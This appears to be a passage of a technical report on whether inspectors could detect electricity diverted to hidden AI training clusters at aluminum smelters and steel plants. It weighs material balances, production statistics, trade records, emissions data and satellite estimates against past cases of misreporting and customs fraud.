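A smelter keeps no stock of electricity, so its balance has one less source of error. But an inspector who finds a gap can't explain it by searching for the missing electricity, as PNC could search for the powder at Tokai. The evidence would have to come from old records or from a cluster that was still there.

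The smelter's balance compares electricity going in with aluminum coming out, so the inspector needs the smelter's intensity (the electricity it uses per tonne of aluminum) to convert one into the other. A plutonium balance doesn't need this conversion because it measures the same material going in and coming out. The operator can change the intensity, and at the reference smelter the assumed error in intensity contributes about three-quarters of the balance's variance.

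An AI cluster needs power for as long as it runs, whereas someone who steals 8 kg of plutonium can keep it without stealing again. Inspectors therefore have repeated chances to detect a cluster that runs for years, and might find it operating during a visit. But an operator could finish a training run, copy the resulting file elsewhere, and shut the cluster down before the annual balance closed.

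The IAEA bases its deadlines for such cases on how long a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. Its estimates range from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. For AI, the equivalent would be the time needed to train a prohibited model.

How long a hidden cluster needs to train a prohibited model depends on which models are prohibited, and no agreement has settled this. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that strictly limit total training computation, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A 60 MW cluster of H100s would reach the lowest limit in about 8 hours, the middle one in three and a half days and the highest in about 11 months. An annual balance might therefore be fast enough under the highest limit but far too slow under the others.

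The two proposals with the highest limit also restrict the speed of a cluster, one to 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other to 10²⁰. At 8-bit precision, about 570 Rubin chips would exceed the lower speed limit and about 5,700 would exceed the higher. Depending on overhead, the smaller cluster would need 1.4 to 3.2 MW and the larger 14 to 32 MW. With the errors assumed here, the balance could not reliably detect either cluster at the reference smelter. Even if output and intensity were known exactly, the 0.5% meter error would put the detection threshold at 13 MW.

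Electricity is also a less direct sign of a violation than plutonium. The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium but 10 tonnes for natural uranium, which needs much more processing before use in a weapon. Diverted electricity is useless for AI without chips, so how much missing power inspectors could tolerate would depend on how well they could track the chips.

Inspectors could account for a smelter's materials much as they do for nuclear material. The plant receives alumina and ships aluminum by weight, and it stores both on site. Each tonne of aluminum chemically requires at least 1.89 tonnes of pure alumina, so inspectors could measure the opening stocks, deliveries, shipments and closing stocks and calculate how much metal the plant had really made. An operator who claimed an extra 62,600 tonnes of aluminum to cover a 100 MW diversion would have to account for about 118,000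 tonnes of alumina that the plant never used.

This mass balance can test the output figure, but it can't show how much electricity the cells needed. If it halved the error in output from 1% to 0.5%, the threshold for detecting diverted power would fall only from 60 to 56 MW.

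## How accurate aluminum and steel production statistics are

The detection thresholds for the reference smelter assume that an inspector knows its output to within about 1%. Published statistics rarely give the output of a single plant. The organizations that compile them combine output from many plants into national or regional totals and have to estimate a large part of those totals.

### Who collects the figures

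A smelter can measure its output fairly easily, since workers weigh the liquid metal soon after they tap it from the cells. The International Aluminium Institute's monthly series, *Primary Aluminium Production*, counts the metal at that stage. Like the Institute's intensity figures, the series relies on voluntary reports and generally covers regions rather than companies. The Institute estimates production in countries whose smelters do not report, including Malaysia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Since January 2025 it has published a single figure for Europe and Russia.

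The Institute also estimates China's output, using information from consultancies and the Chinese industry association, so it estimates more of the world's aluminum than it counts. Of the 6.08 million tonnes it gave for September 2025, only 2.23 million came from outside China and the non-reporting countries, and the other 63% was an estimate, according to SMM's *IAI Releases September Global Primary Aluminum Production Data* (2025). The Institute also revises its figures. *Global primary aluminum production hits 6.3 million tons in Jan* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Institute had already changed December's total by the time it released January's.

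The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes production figures by country once a year. The latest edition, *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026), puts world output at 74.0 million tonnes in 2025, up from 72.8 million in 2024. All the 2025 figures are estimates, as are the 2024 figures for Brazil, India, Malaysia and Norway. The agency substantially revised Malaysia's 2024 figure after consulting company and government reports. A national figure reveals a plant's output only if the country has a single smelter, and the US total of 660,000 tonnes covers at least four. The agency also publishes monthly US figures, but *Aluminum in December 2025* (USGS, 2026) did not appear until April.

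Estimates of world aluminum production agree more closely than the separate estimates for China and the rest of the world. The International Aluminium Institute's figure for China in 2025 was 44.2 million tonnes. According to Mysteel, that was 60% of the world total, which is consistent with the 73.8 million tonnes that AL Circle reports for the world. The USGS world total is only 0.3% higher, but its figure for China is 0.8 million tonnes higher. Its figure for the rest of the world must therefore be about half a million tonnes lower, which is as much as the reference smelter makes in a year.

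For steel, the industry association worldsteel publishes monthly figures by country, and it had the total for December 2025 ready by January 23 (worldsteel, 2026). The series covers 70 countries, which made about 98% of the world's steel in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026). *Global steel production declined by 2% in 2025* (Jardim, 2026) reports world output of 1.85 billion tonnes that year, so the countries outside the series made about 37 million tonnes. *World Steel in Figures 2026* (worldsteel, 2026) puts China's output at 960.8 million tonnes in 2025, down from 1,005.1 million in 2024. It also lists output by company, using tonnages that member companies declare themselves. A company normally counts all the steel from any subsidiary in which it owns more than half, so its figure can't be matched to a particular mill.

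China's statistics matter most, since the country also makes just over half of the world's steel. The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) compiles the official figures and publishes many of them monthly. *Accuracy and Reliability of China's Energy Statistics* (Sinton, 2001) explained that the bureau relied on provincial branches, which relied on local ones, and could not independently verify their reports. In 2006 the government put the statistical survey teams directly under the bureau to reduce the influence of local officials, according to China Brief's *China's Botched Coal Statistics*.

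### The steel missing from China's output

Until 2017, China's official figures left out tens of millions of tonnes of steel a year from illegal induction furnaces. These furnaces melt scrap by using a magnetic field to create electric currents in the metal. Operators have little control over the steel's composition, so it is dangerous when passed off as quality steel. S&P Global reports that the government had been trying to get rid of the furnaces since 2002.

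No official figures existed for the furnaces' capacity, and estimates of their output vary widely. S&P Global estimated capacity at 80 to 120 million tonnes a year and production at 30 to 50 million tonnes in 2016. Marcus and Villa made higher estimates for the consultancy World Steel Dynamics in *Analyzing Chinese Steelmaking Data* (2018). The table compares them with reported output.

| Year | Reported crude steel (million t) | Unreported induction steel (million t) | Unreported as a share of reported |
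|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 815 | 30 | 3.7% |
| 2014 | 823 | 40 | 4.9% |
| 2015 | 804 | 50 | 6.2% |
| 2016 | 808 | 60 | 7.4% |
| 2017 | 840 | 20 | 2.4% |

If these estimates are right, output including the induction furnaces fell by 8 million tonnes in 2017, while the official figures showed a rise of 32 million. Marcus and Villa add that the official figures might have omitted another 20 million tonnes a year from blast furnaces, assuming that some smaller mills did not report their night-time output.

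The induction steel was missing from the statistics because the people making it were hiding from the authorities. According to S&P Global, they tended not to issue invoices and employed few permanent staff. Traders told S&P Global that some operators took their furnaces apart before an inspection and reassembled them afterwards, and sold the steel locally under labels forged to look like those of reputable mills.

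The crackdown began with Huada, a fairly small steelmaker in Jiangsu province, which was revealed in July 2016 to have illegally produced up to 175,000 tonnes of low-quality steel. Inspectors then found 63 offending companies in ten of the province's cities, with a combined capacity of 12.33 million tonnes, according to the State Council's *Two steel producers punished for violating capacity cut rules* (2016). The government held 111 officials accountable, including a vice-governor. Other provinces started their own searches in December. Tan (2017), in *Timeline*, reports that in January the government set a June 30 deadline for closing every illegal furnace and barred scrap processors from supplying them. By late April it had closed more than 500 mills with a combined capacity of 119 million tonnes, according to SMM's *CISA* (2017).

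Inspectors found the furnaces by visiting them. The clearest statistical evidence came later, as an apparent boom after the furnaces closed. Scrap that had gone to them now went to legal mills, and official scrap use rose by 64.2% in 2017, to 147.9 million tonnes. The Bureau of International Recycling, a trade association, traced the anomaly to roughly 60 million tonnes of scrap that the hidden furnaces had used in 2016 (Recycling Today, 2018). Measured steel demand also jumped. Worldsteel forecast 12.4% growth for 2017 but thought the underlying rate was 3% (Recycling Today, 2017). The difference implies that the 2016 figure missed about 62 million tonnes. Both numbers support Marcus and Villa's estimate over S&P Global's lower one, although legal mills also had other reasons to use more scrap.

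Melting 60 million tonnes of scrap takes at least 22 TWh, based on the theoretical minimum of 369 kWh/t. Over a year, that is an average load of 2.5 GW, or 25 times that of the 100 MW cluster. An inspector who compared electricity use with reported steel output would have found this power unexplained, even though none of it went to computers.

Officials later used electricity records to stop the furnaces from reopening. In November 2017 the Fushun city government, in northeastern China, told the local power company to report the monthly electricity use of every listed steel company to district officials. The power company also had to report month-on-month changes at the city's largest electricity users, and officials had to follow up with prompt visits. This comes close to output accounting, with readings from a utility rather than the plant. But the order did not require anyone to compare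 electricity use with output, so it would probably be better at detecting a furnace that restarted than one that had never stopped.

SMM's *What's Impact on China Steel Production after Restriction Policy in Winter Months?* (2017) reports that several northern cities would have to halve blast-furnace production for the winter, as measured by actual power consumption. This use of electricity data made less sense, because a mill's power use is a poor measure of how much iron its blast furnaces make.

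### Rawski's challenge to China's growth figures

The best-known attempt to check official output against energy use concerned China's whole economy. Rawski (2001), in *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?*, pointed out that official GDP grew by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while energy use fell by 12.8%. For both figures to be right, energy use per unit of GDP would have had to fall by 30% in three years. Energy use had risen in all the earlier periods of fast growth that Rawski examined in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China.

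Other figures looked just as odd. Official statistics showed industrial production rising by 10.75% in 1998, although physical output fell for 53 of 94 major products. Rawski suggested that the economy had grown by between 0.4% and 11.4% from 1998 to 2001, compared with an official 34.5%, but called his estimates little more than guesses.

Sinton replied that the energy figures were themselves unreliable. Electricity use had kept rising along with industrial output, and the reported fall in energy use came from coal. The government had begun closing small coal mines in 1998, so any mine that stayed open illegally had a reason not to report its production. Over 1999 and 2000, reported coal use exceeded reported production by 370 million tonnes, more than trade or shrinking stockpiles could explain. Sinton calculated that if half of the 46,000 closed mines had reopened and each had produced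 a typical 8,000 tonnes a year, together they would have supplied about 183 million tonnes annually, almost exactly the average annual gap.

Some of the fall was probably real. Sinton and Fridley discuss ten possible explanations in *What Goes Up* (2000), including the closure of inefficient state factories, a shift towards lighter industry and the use of better coal. In *Comments on Recent Energy Statistics from China* (2003), they still considered the fall not fully explained and attributed it to both such changes and faulty statistics.

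The official energy figures then moved in the direction Sinton expected. The series Sinton and Fridley tabulated in 2003 shows energy use falling by about 6% between 1997 and 2000, less than half the drop Rawski had started from. In 2015, the statistics bureau made a much larger correction, using a national economic census to raise its figure for 2012 coal use from 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* (2015) argues that poor data collection was a more likely cause of the undercount than concealment. The same revision raised the non-fossil energy figure by an even larger percentage, and the government had no obvious reason to hide non-fossil energy.

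But correcting the energy data still left the growth figures in doubt. Even with a 6% fall in energy use, energy use per unit of GDP would have had to drop by 24% in three years. Rawski showed that the official figures were hard to reconcile, but the comparison could not show how much of the mismatch came from exaggerated growth, missing coal or real gains in efficiency.

A gap at a smelter is also ambiguous but should be easier to resolve, because a smelter makes one product and the physics of its cells limits how much its electricity use per tonne can change, whereas a national economy can change what it makes. Electricity figures are also more reliable than coal figures because electricity is easy to meter. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly said in 2007 that GDP figures were "man-made" and that electricity consumption was one of only three indicators worth trusting (Holz 2015,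 *The Quality of China's Gross Domestic Product Statistics*).

Even electricity figures are only as independent as whoever reports them. *Understanding Energy Intensity Data in China* (Wang, 2011) proposes that statisticians use utilities' meters and invoices instead of company surveys, and an inspector should insist on the same. If a smelter generates its own power, estimating that generation from the coal burned would mean relying on the fuel with the worst record of misreporting.

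The Chinese cases also suggest considering whether a company has a reason to overstate or understate its output. The induction furnaces and small mines hid their production because it was illegal. A smelter that exceeded its permitted capacity might understate its output for the same reason. Its electricity use would then look too high for the metal it reported, just as it would if the smelter were powering a cluster. China's aluminum output is now above the national capacity limit, so underreporting is a plausible explanation for a gap that doesn't involve AI.

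### Records from individual plants

Chinese inspectors already compare electricity use with output at individual smelters to save energy. In 2018, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a handbook for these audits, *电解铝企业能耗专项监察工作手册*. Each company first reports the output, electricity use, current and cell type of every potline. A local energy inspection agency then checks the report for consistency and visits the plant.

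During the visit, inspectors compare the annual figures with the monthly accounts and with at least one month of daily production reports. They can also check the original energy records for one to three days of their choice. They check that the meters and scales have valid calibration certificates, spot-check the number and type of cells, and review how the company measures its stocks and raw materials. The head of the company and the inspectors sign the findings, which go to the province and then to the ministry.

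These audits cover most of what output accounting needs. They separate the electricity used by the cells, the auxiliary equipment and the casthouse, which avoids confusion over what a gate meter includes. The number of cells and the current would also let an inspector use Faraday's law to calculate the maximum possible output. Captive power should be in the figures too, since an official definition of smelters' electricity use, *主要技术指标含义及计算方法*, includes electricity from a company's own power stations.

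The audits are much less useful if the government itself is diverting the electricity, because the inspectors work for it. Local officials may not want honest figures even when the central government does. China Brief reports that local governments in mining regions underreported coal because they wanted the tax revenue.

Smelters also had a financial reason to understate how much electricity they used per tonne. Under the rules in the 2018 handbook, a potline whose cells used more than 13,700 kWh of alternating current per tonne paid a surcharge of 0.02 yuan per kWh, and one that used more than 13,800 paid 0.08 yuan. Suppose a smelter made 500,000 tonnes a year at 13,900 kWh/t. If the surcharge applied to all the cells' electricity, it would cost the smelter 556 million yuan a year. By overstating its output by 7,300 tonnes, or 1.5%, the smelter could lower its reported use to 13,700 kWh/t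 and pay no surcharge. The same false entry could hide about 11 MW of diverted power. An auditor who discovered it could reasonably suspect the company of dodging the surcharge and might look no further.

China's carbon market now provides a second set of plant records. Steel and aluminum producers entered it in 2025, and companies on the list of major emitters have to report under detailed guidelines. The steel guideline, *企业温室气体排放核算与报告指南 钢铁行业* (2024), has a chapter on production data and requires each company to have a data quality control plan. Under *企业温室气体排放核查技术指南 铝冶炼行业* (2024), verifiers are to check a smelter's basic details, which parts of the plant its figures cover and how it calculated them. Climate Cooperation China reports that the environment ministry also plans monthly data filing and more on-site inspections. Provincial environment departments draw up the list of companies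 and manage them, according to *China MEE Issues Notice on 2026 National Carbon Emissions Trading Market Operations* (Liu, 2026).

The carbon records are likely to be more useful for checking metal output than electricity use. The 2026 allocation plan covers steel producers' direct emissions, which exclude emissions from generating the electricity they buy from the grid. Mysteel reports that the plan also calls for tighter control of emissions from captive power plants, which might improve records of the fuel those plants burn.

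An inspector with access to both sets of records could check whether a smelter declared the same output to the industry ministry and the environment ministry. A mismatch would be worth investigating, but matching figures could both be false, because the smelter may have a reason to exaggerate to each ministry. Exaggerating to the industry ministry could let it avoid the electricity surcharge. Mysteel reports that companies receive free carbon allowances under a formula based on emissions intensity. If a smelter's allowances rise with its output, it also gains by exaggerating to the environment ministry.

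## How raw materials, trade and emissions can test declared output

In case B, a smelter frees 100 MW by closing cells but still declares the 62,600 tonnes of aluminum those cells would have made. To hide this, it has to falsify its records of raw materials and of where the metal went. Suppliers, customers and foreign customs offices hold their own records of the same transactions, which the operator can't easily change.

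### The alumina balance

The European Environment Agency's *2.C.3 Aluminium production* (2013) gives the overall reaction in a smelting cell:

2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

Each tonne of aluminum takes at least 1.89 tonnes of pure alumina and 0.33 tonnes of carbon. Smelters need slightly more alumina than this because the alumina they use contains impurities and moisture, and some escapes as dust. The International Aluminium Institute's *Aluminium Carbon Footprint FAQs* rounds the alumina figure to 2 tonnes. The reference smelter is assumed to use 1.93 tonnes.

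To make 500,000 tonnes of aluminum, the smelter would need 965,000 tonnes of alumina a year. If it really made 437,400 tonnes, it used only 844,000, so the operator would have to account for another 121,000 tonnes that the smelter never used. If the operator left this alumina out of the accounts, the smelter would appear to use only 1.69 tonnes of alumina per tonne of metal, which is chemically impossible. Even if the operator claimed perfectly pure alumina and no losses, it could exaggerate output by only about 10,500 tonnes, enough to hide 17 MW.

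To hide more diverted electricity, the smelter has to account for alumina its cells never used. It could claim to have drawn down its stocks, but an assumed stock of 50,000 tonnes would run out in five months. It could forge deliveries, but the supplier, the port and the railway would have no matching records. It could also buy the alumina and leave it unused, but the surplus would grow by 121,000 tonnes a year, enough to cover a soccer field about 17 meters deep. Selling the surplus secretly would leave records with the buyer.

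An inspector can set an alarm level for this balance in the same way as for plutonium. Assume that the inspector gets delivery weights from the suppliers, accurate to 0.5%, measures opening and closing stocks of 50,000 tonnes to within 5% each, and knows the alumina used per tonne of metal to within 1%. The combined standard deviation is

√(4,825² + 2,500² + 2,500² + 9,650²) ≈ 11,400 tonnes of alumina.

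Multiplying the standard deviation by 3.29 gives a detection threshold of about 37,000 tonnes of alumina, or 19,400 tonnes of aluminum. Producing that much less aluminum would free 31 MW if the operator closes cells and 48 MW if it lowers the current, which reduces output less per megawatt. A 100 MW diversion would exceed the threshold in either case, at about 11 standard deviations for closed cells and 7 for a lower current. A 10 MW diversion would be only about one standard deviation.

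The balance is harder to trust if the smelter's parent company also refines the alumina, because one company then controls both sets of delivery records. The inspector could check the bauxite instead, but the Institute puts the amount needed at 4 to 6 tonnes per tonne of aluminum, depending on location. Without measurements from the refinery, that range is too wide to reveal a 12.5% exaggeration.

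### Anodes and aluminum fluoride

The other materials are less informative. The table assumes typical use of each and shows how much the smelter would appear to use if the operator declared 500,000 tonnes of aluminum but bought only enough material for 437,400.

| Material | Assumed use per tonne | Needed for the false 62,600 t | Apparent use per tonne | Is this possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alumina | 1.93 t | 121,000 t | 1.69 t | No, the minimum is 1.89 t |
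| Anode carbon | 0.42 t | 26,300 t | 0.37 t | Yes, the minimum is 0.33 t |
| Aluminum fluoride | 15 kg | 940 t | 13 kg | Yes |

Smelters use more carbon than the reaction requires because air burns some of the anode and some of the metal turns back into oxide. An operator could therefore attribute low carbon use to better anodes. To test that claim, the inspector would need the plant's past carbon use and the number of anodes it changed.

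The inspector would also need to know whether the plant reports gross or net anode consumption. Gross consumption counts the whole anode, while net consumption subtracts the unused stub, which the anode plant can recycle. The International Aluminium Institute switched from net to gross in its inventory of the industry's material use, so comparing a plant's net figure with the newer inventory would show a difference unrelated to output.

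Aluminum fluoride is a poor check because its use depends on more than the amount of metal made. The European Environment Agency explains that smelters add it partly to neutralize sodium oxide, an impurity in the alumina:

3 Na₂O + 4 AlF₃ → 2 Na₃AlF₆ + Al₂O₃

Each kilogram of sodium oxide in the alumina uses up about 1.8 kg of aluminum fluoride. To offset the sodium oxide, a smelter would need about 10 kg of aluminum fluoride per tonne of metal if the alumina contained 0.3% sodium oxide, and about 17 kg if it contained 0.5%. A change of alumina supplier could therefore affect fluoride use far more than a 12.5% change in output would.

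Collecting this information from individual plants is practical, at least where they cooperate. For a study of emissions from making steel and aluminum, the US International Trade Commission (USITC) sent facilities questionnaires asking about their production, fuel use, inputs and where those inputs came from. It combined the answers with public data. An inspector could ask the suppliers named in such answers how much they had delivered.

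### Raw materials for steel

The main check on an arc furnace is the amount of metal charged into it. Suppose a furnace makes 1 million tonnes of steel a year at 450 kWh/t, and its operator diverts 10 MW and hides this by overstating output. The operator would have to invent about 195,000 tonnes of steel a year and, at an assumed 1.1 tonnes of scrap per tonne of steel, 214,000 tonnes of scrap. Hiding a 100 MW diversion would take about 2.1 million tonnes of invented scrap, nearly twice what the furnace really melts. The figures would be similar if the operator claimed to use reduced iron that was 90% iron instead of scrap.

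Scrap purchases are easier to fake than alumina purchases because many small dealers sell scrap, and its dirt content varies. Large discrepancies still show up, as they did when China closed its illegal induction furnaces. Graphite electrode purchases add little evidence because the false 195,000 tonnes of steel would take only about 290 tonnes of electrodes, assuming 1.5 kg per tonne, and electrode wear depends on how the operator runs the arc.

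A hydrogen plant has a firmer chemical limit, since each tonne of iron takes at least 1.43 tonnes of pure iron oxide. A plant that declared 250,000 tonnes of nonexistent iron to hide 100 MW would have to account for at least 357,000 tonnes of ore. A blast-furnace works would also need coal, about 0.77 tonnes per tonne of steel according to SteelWatch's *Sunsetting Coal in Steel Production*. But it has little reason to overstate its steel output, because that output is a poor guide to its electricity use.

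### Apparent consumption

The false aluminum also has to go somewhere. Statisticians estimate how much metal a country uses from its apparent consumption:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − growth in stocks

Suppose a country's only smelter declares an output of 500,000 tonnes of aluminum. The country imports 20,000 tonnes, exports 400,000 and adds 10,000 to its stocks, so its apparent consumption is 110,000 tonnes. If the smelter never made 62,600 of those declared tonnes, the country's factories used only 47,400. An inspector who asked the main manufacturers of cables, cans and window frames how much aluminum they had bought would find less than half the expected amount.

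This works because the country is small and exports most of its metal. In China, 62,600 tonnes is about 0.14% of annual output, and published estimates of that output differ by far more, 0.8 million tonnes. Apparent consumption is also calculated by adding and subtracting the other figures, so it includes their errors, as it did in 2017, when China's steel consumption appeared to boom.

The operator could instead claim that the metal was in storage. It would then have to show inspectors another 62,600 tonnes of ingots every year the diversion continued, and ingots are easy to count and weigh.

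### Mirror statistics

If the smelter claims to export the invented metal, an inspector can compare mirror statistics, which are two countries' records of the same trade. A gap between them is similar to the shipper-receiver difference that revealed the leak at THORP. If the smelter's country recorded 400,000 tonnes of aluminum exports and its partners recorded only 337,400 tonnes of imports, the 62,600-tonne gap would match the invented metal.

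The same comparison works for alumina, and may work better. If a smelter imports all its alumina and claims to have used 965,000 tonnes, its suppliers' governments should have recorded exports of about that much. The smelter's own government could not change those records without help, even if it were behind the diversion. The method does not work for alumina refined in the smelter's own country.

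Two countries' figures for the same trade rarely match exactly, even when everyone reports honestly. Customs offices often leave international freight and insurance out of the value of exports but include them in the value of imports, so an inspector should compare weights instead of values. Annual totals can also differ because metal that leaves in December may arrive in January. If a smelter's monthly exports rise from 25,000 tonnes one December to 30,000 the next and the voyage takes a month, the importing countries will record 5,000 tonnes less than it shipped that year.

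Other mismatches can last much longer. If a trader resells a shipment at a port in a third country, the exporter may record that port as the destination, while the final buyer records the smelter's country as the origin. One customs office may classify a cast bar as raw aluminum and another as a semi-finished product. Metal can sit in a bonded warehouse, where owners can store goods without paying duty, and some countries don't count it as an import until it leaves. A 62,600-tonne gap could therefore be innocent, but the inspector can test each explanation by asking for the shipping documents and visiting the warehouse.

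### Tax evasion and missing imports

Gaps in trade data can also come from fraud unrelated to hidden computing. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product, and tested whether the gap was larger for products that China taxed more heavily. In the 1998 data, a one-percentage-point increase in the tax rate was associated with a 3% increase in evasion. They found a similar result for changes between 1997 and 1998, and the effect was stronger at high tax rates.

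Importers seem to have both understated the value of their goods and declared them as other products. The gap for a product tended to be smaller when closely related products had higher taxes, presumably because importers declared those products as the one with the lower tax. This pattern was stronger in quantities than in values, so an inspector who compares tonnages to avoid the effect of freight costs can still be misled by false descriptions. Adding together all the forms of aluminum that an importer could plausibly pass off as one another would remove some of that error.

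The study also gives a reason not to assume that the exporter is lying. If an importer leaves aluminum off its declaration to evade tax, recorded exports will exceed recorded imports, just as they would if a smelter had invented the shipments. The inspector should check whether the importing country taxes aluminum heavily and whether the gap began when the tax changed.

Comparing two governments' trade totals is harder for Hong Kong because so much trade passes through it, equal to 259% of its GDP in 1998. Fisman and Wei later investigated whether traders used Hong Kong to evade Chinese tariffs. Sending goods through it brought no legal tax advantage, since China applied the same tariffs to Hong Kong as to other economies. An inspector following aluminum through a similar port would need the traders' records as well as the two governments' totals.

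### China Zhongwang's aluminum pallets

Records can match and still be false, as a fraud involving China Zhongwang showed. The company was Asia's largest maker of aluminum extrusions, long shapes made by pushing metal through a die. In 2011 the United States imposed duties on certain Chinese extrusions, at rates of up to 400% for China Zhongwang's, according to Courthouse News. The company then had extrusions spot-welded together so it could import them as pallets, which were finished goods not subject to the duties. The IRS puts the evaded duties at $1.8 billion.

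Southern California companies controlled by Zhongtian Liu, China Zhongwang's chairman, bought the aluminum with money that China Zhongwang supplied. The Justice Department said the sales inflated China Zhongwang's revenue to deceive investors. Light Metal Age reports that Liu's companies imported 2.2 million pallets and had no customers for them.

Comparing the two countries' customs records might not have exposed the scheme, because the product codes, weights and values could all agree if both sides described the goods as pallets. Invoices and bank payments would agree too, because Liu controlled both ends of the sale. The scheme was easier to detect after the sale, because pallets that nobody wanted had to be stored in a warehouse. American extrusion producers took their evidence to the US Department of Commerce in March 2017, and in June it ruled that the pallets were subject to the duties,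 according to Wiley Rein's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Decision on Zhongwang Holdings Ltd.’s Fake Aluminum* (2017).

Unlike China Zhongwang, a smelter that invents its output would have no real metal to ship, but it could use the same arrangement to invent buyers and payments. An inspector should therefore follow the metal to a customer that the smelter's owner does not control.

### Perfluorocarbons

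Smelters also release perfluorocarbons, mainly CF₄ and smaller amounts of C₂F₆. These are powerful greenhouse gases that last for thousands of years. They form mostly during anode effects, when the current starts to break down the fluoride salts in the bath. An inspector might hope to estimate a smelter's output from these gases without relying on its accounts.

However, perfluorocarbon emissions also depend on how well the smelter controls its cells. The International Aluminium Institute's guidance calculates the gas released per tonne of aluminum from the minutes each cell spends in anode effects per day, then multiplies it by output. Suppose the reference smelter's cells average 30 seconds a day. If output fell by 12.5%, emissions would fall by the same percentage, but an increase of just over 4 seconds a day in anode effects would bring them back to their original level.

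Cells can also release perfluorocarbons at lower voltages, without a full anode effect. The Institute added these emissions to its inventory only recently, following newer international guidance. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment (2026) says that the European Commission's and China's guidelines for estimating perfluorocarbons no longer match that guidance. Two honest smelters could therefore report different emissions by following different rules.

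Scientists can estimate emissions without company reports by measuring the gases in the atmosphere and using wind models to trace their sources. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* used measurements from nine sites to estimate that China's CF₄ emissions rose from 4,700 tonnes in 2012 to 8,300 tonnes in 2021 (68% uncertainty range 7,700 to 8,900 tonnes).

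The estimate of China's total CF₄ emissions has an uncertainty of about 7%, which is accurate for a whole country but far too coarse for one plant. If the reference smelter produced 1% of those emissions, a 12.5% cut in its output of CF₄ would lower the national total by about 0.13%, less than one-fiftieth of the uncertainty.

Guo and Fang (2024), in *Revealing the global emission gaps for fully fluorinated greenhouse gases*, found that emission estimates from the atmosphere generally agreed with one another within their uncertainties, but global inventories based on industrial activity did not. Inventories of the six gases they examined differed by up to 83% to 93%, depending on the gas. The gap between measured and reported emissions therefore depends heavily on which inventory the inspector uses, so it is weak evidence of whether a smelter has exaggerated its output.

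### What satellites can see of steel plants

To detect a 12.5% change in output with the usual error rates, an inspector needs an estimate with a standard deviation of at most about 3.8%. Satellite estimates of steel production are not yet that accurate.

Most satellite methods rely on heat. The research group TransitionZero estimates steel output for Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes emissions estimates for individual plants. TransitionZero's *Satellites and steel decarbonisation* (2024) explains that its staff outline each blast furnace, coke oven and sinter plant by hand on satellite images, then estimate output from the intensity of the infrared hotspots above them. The method covers 345 steel plants, but not those that use only arc furnaces. Clouds hide the plants on some passes, and each pixel is 20 meters across. TransitionZero says the accuracy of the estimates is difficult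 to test because the industry does not publish output for each plant.

*Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry* (2026) tried a simpler method on two steelworks in Asturias, Spain. It counted unusually hot pixels in 1,246 satellite images from 2016 to 2024 and fitted a straight line relating the yearly count to steel output. It also used data up to 2023 to predict 2024 output for three countries. The table compares the errors in these predictions with those from an earlier version of TransitionZero's method, described in *The Spotlight Effect* (2021).

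| Estimate | Compared with | Error |
|---|---|---|
| TransitionZero, several countries | Monthly national output | 18% on average, 9% to 28% by country |
| Hot pixels, Spain | National output in 2024 | −8.8% to +5.7% |
| Hot pixels, France | National output in 2024 | +0.1% to +14.6% |
| Hot pixels, Germany | National output in 2024 | −15.1% to −12.6% |

The German estimates were off by about as much as the diversion would change output, even though the researchers had fitted the line to eight earlier years of German data. All these errors are for whole countries, and errors at single plants could be larger because they would have less chance to cancel out. For Asturias, the researchers had only national figures, which they divided between the two works by capacity.

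They also report R² values often above 0.93 (1 is perfect) for the fit between hot pixels and output. But they forced the line through zero, which makes a high R² easy to get. With the usual formula for such a fit, a satellite signal that never changed would give an R² of about 0.99 if annual output varied by 10% around its average.

Satellites can detect larger changes in output. Climate TRACE estimated that output at the Gary Works in Indiana fell by about 25% between the first and second quarters of 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand. In Asturias, the number of hot pixels at one blast furnace fell by about half between 2019 and 2020, though the researchers treat this as a sign of the general trend, not a precise measurement.

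In *A Geospatial Approach to Measuring Economic Activity*, Yang, Ai and Arkolakis (2025) trained models on combined air pollution, night light and temperature data to predict where steel plants were and how much they made. The models located about 40% of the plants that were not in their training data to within a kilometer. This could help an inspector find an undeclared steel plant, but the inspector would still need an accurate estimate of output for a known plant.

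### Climate TRACE's figures for smelters

Aluminum is harder to observe because the cells are indoors and under covers. In Climate TRACE's *Conversations with the Coalition* (2024), the TransitionZero staff who cover aluminum and steel say that satellite signals from heavy industry are weak and that companies have given them little data to check against. They combine the data they have with published production totals, which they divide among plants.

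Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025), in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*, set out the general calculation:

- Activity = capacity × share of capacity in use
- Emissions = activity × emissions per unit of activity

An estimate of a smelter's activity, meaning its metal output, can help an inspector only if somebody measured how much of the plant's capacity was in use. Climate TRACE's data on two Chinese smelters suggest that this isn't always done. Inzonex, a website that republishes the data, lists a capacity of 1,714,000 tonnes and emissions of 3,642,487 tonnes for one plant (*Xinjiang aluminium plant*), and a capacity of 430,000 tonnes and emissions of 913,809 tonnes for the other (*Lanzhou, Gansu aluminium plant*). Emissions divided by capacity is 2.1251 for both. Climate TRACE probably multiplied each plant's capacity by the same number, in which case a 12.5%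 fall in output at one of them would not appear in its estimate.

Climate TRACE's monthly figures may also be less informative than they look. Lancellotti and colleagues explain that it divides some annual estimates into months using standard seasonal patterns, and fills some gaps with the plant's figure for the same month of an earlier year. Peer-reviewed methods cover only 36.9% of the manufacturing emissions it reports, compared with 99.4% for electricity generation.

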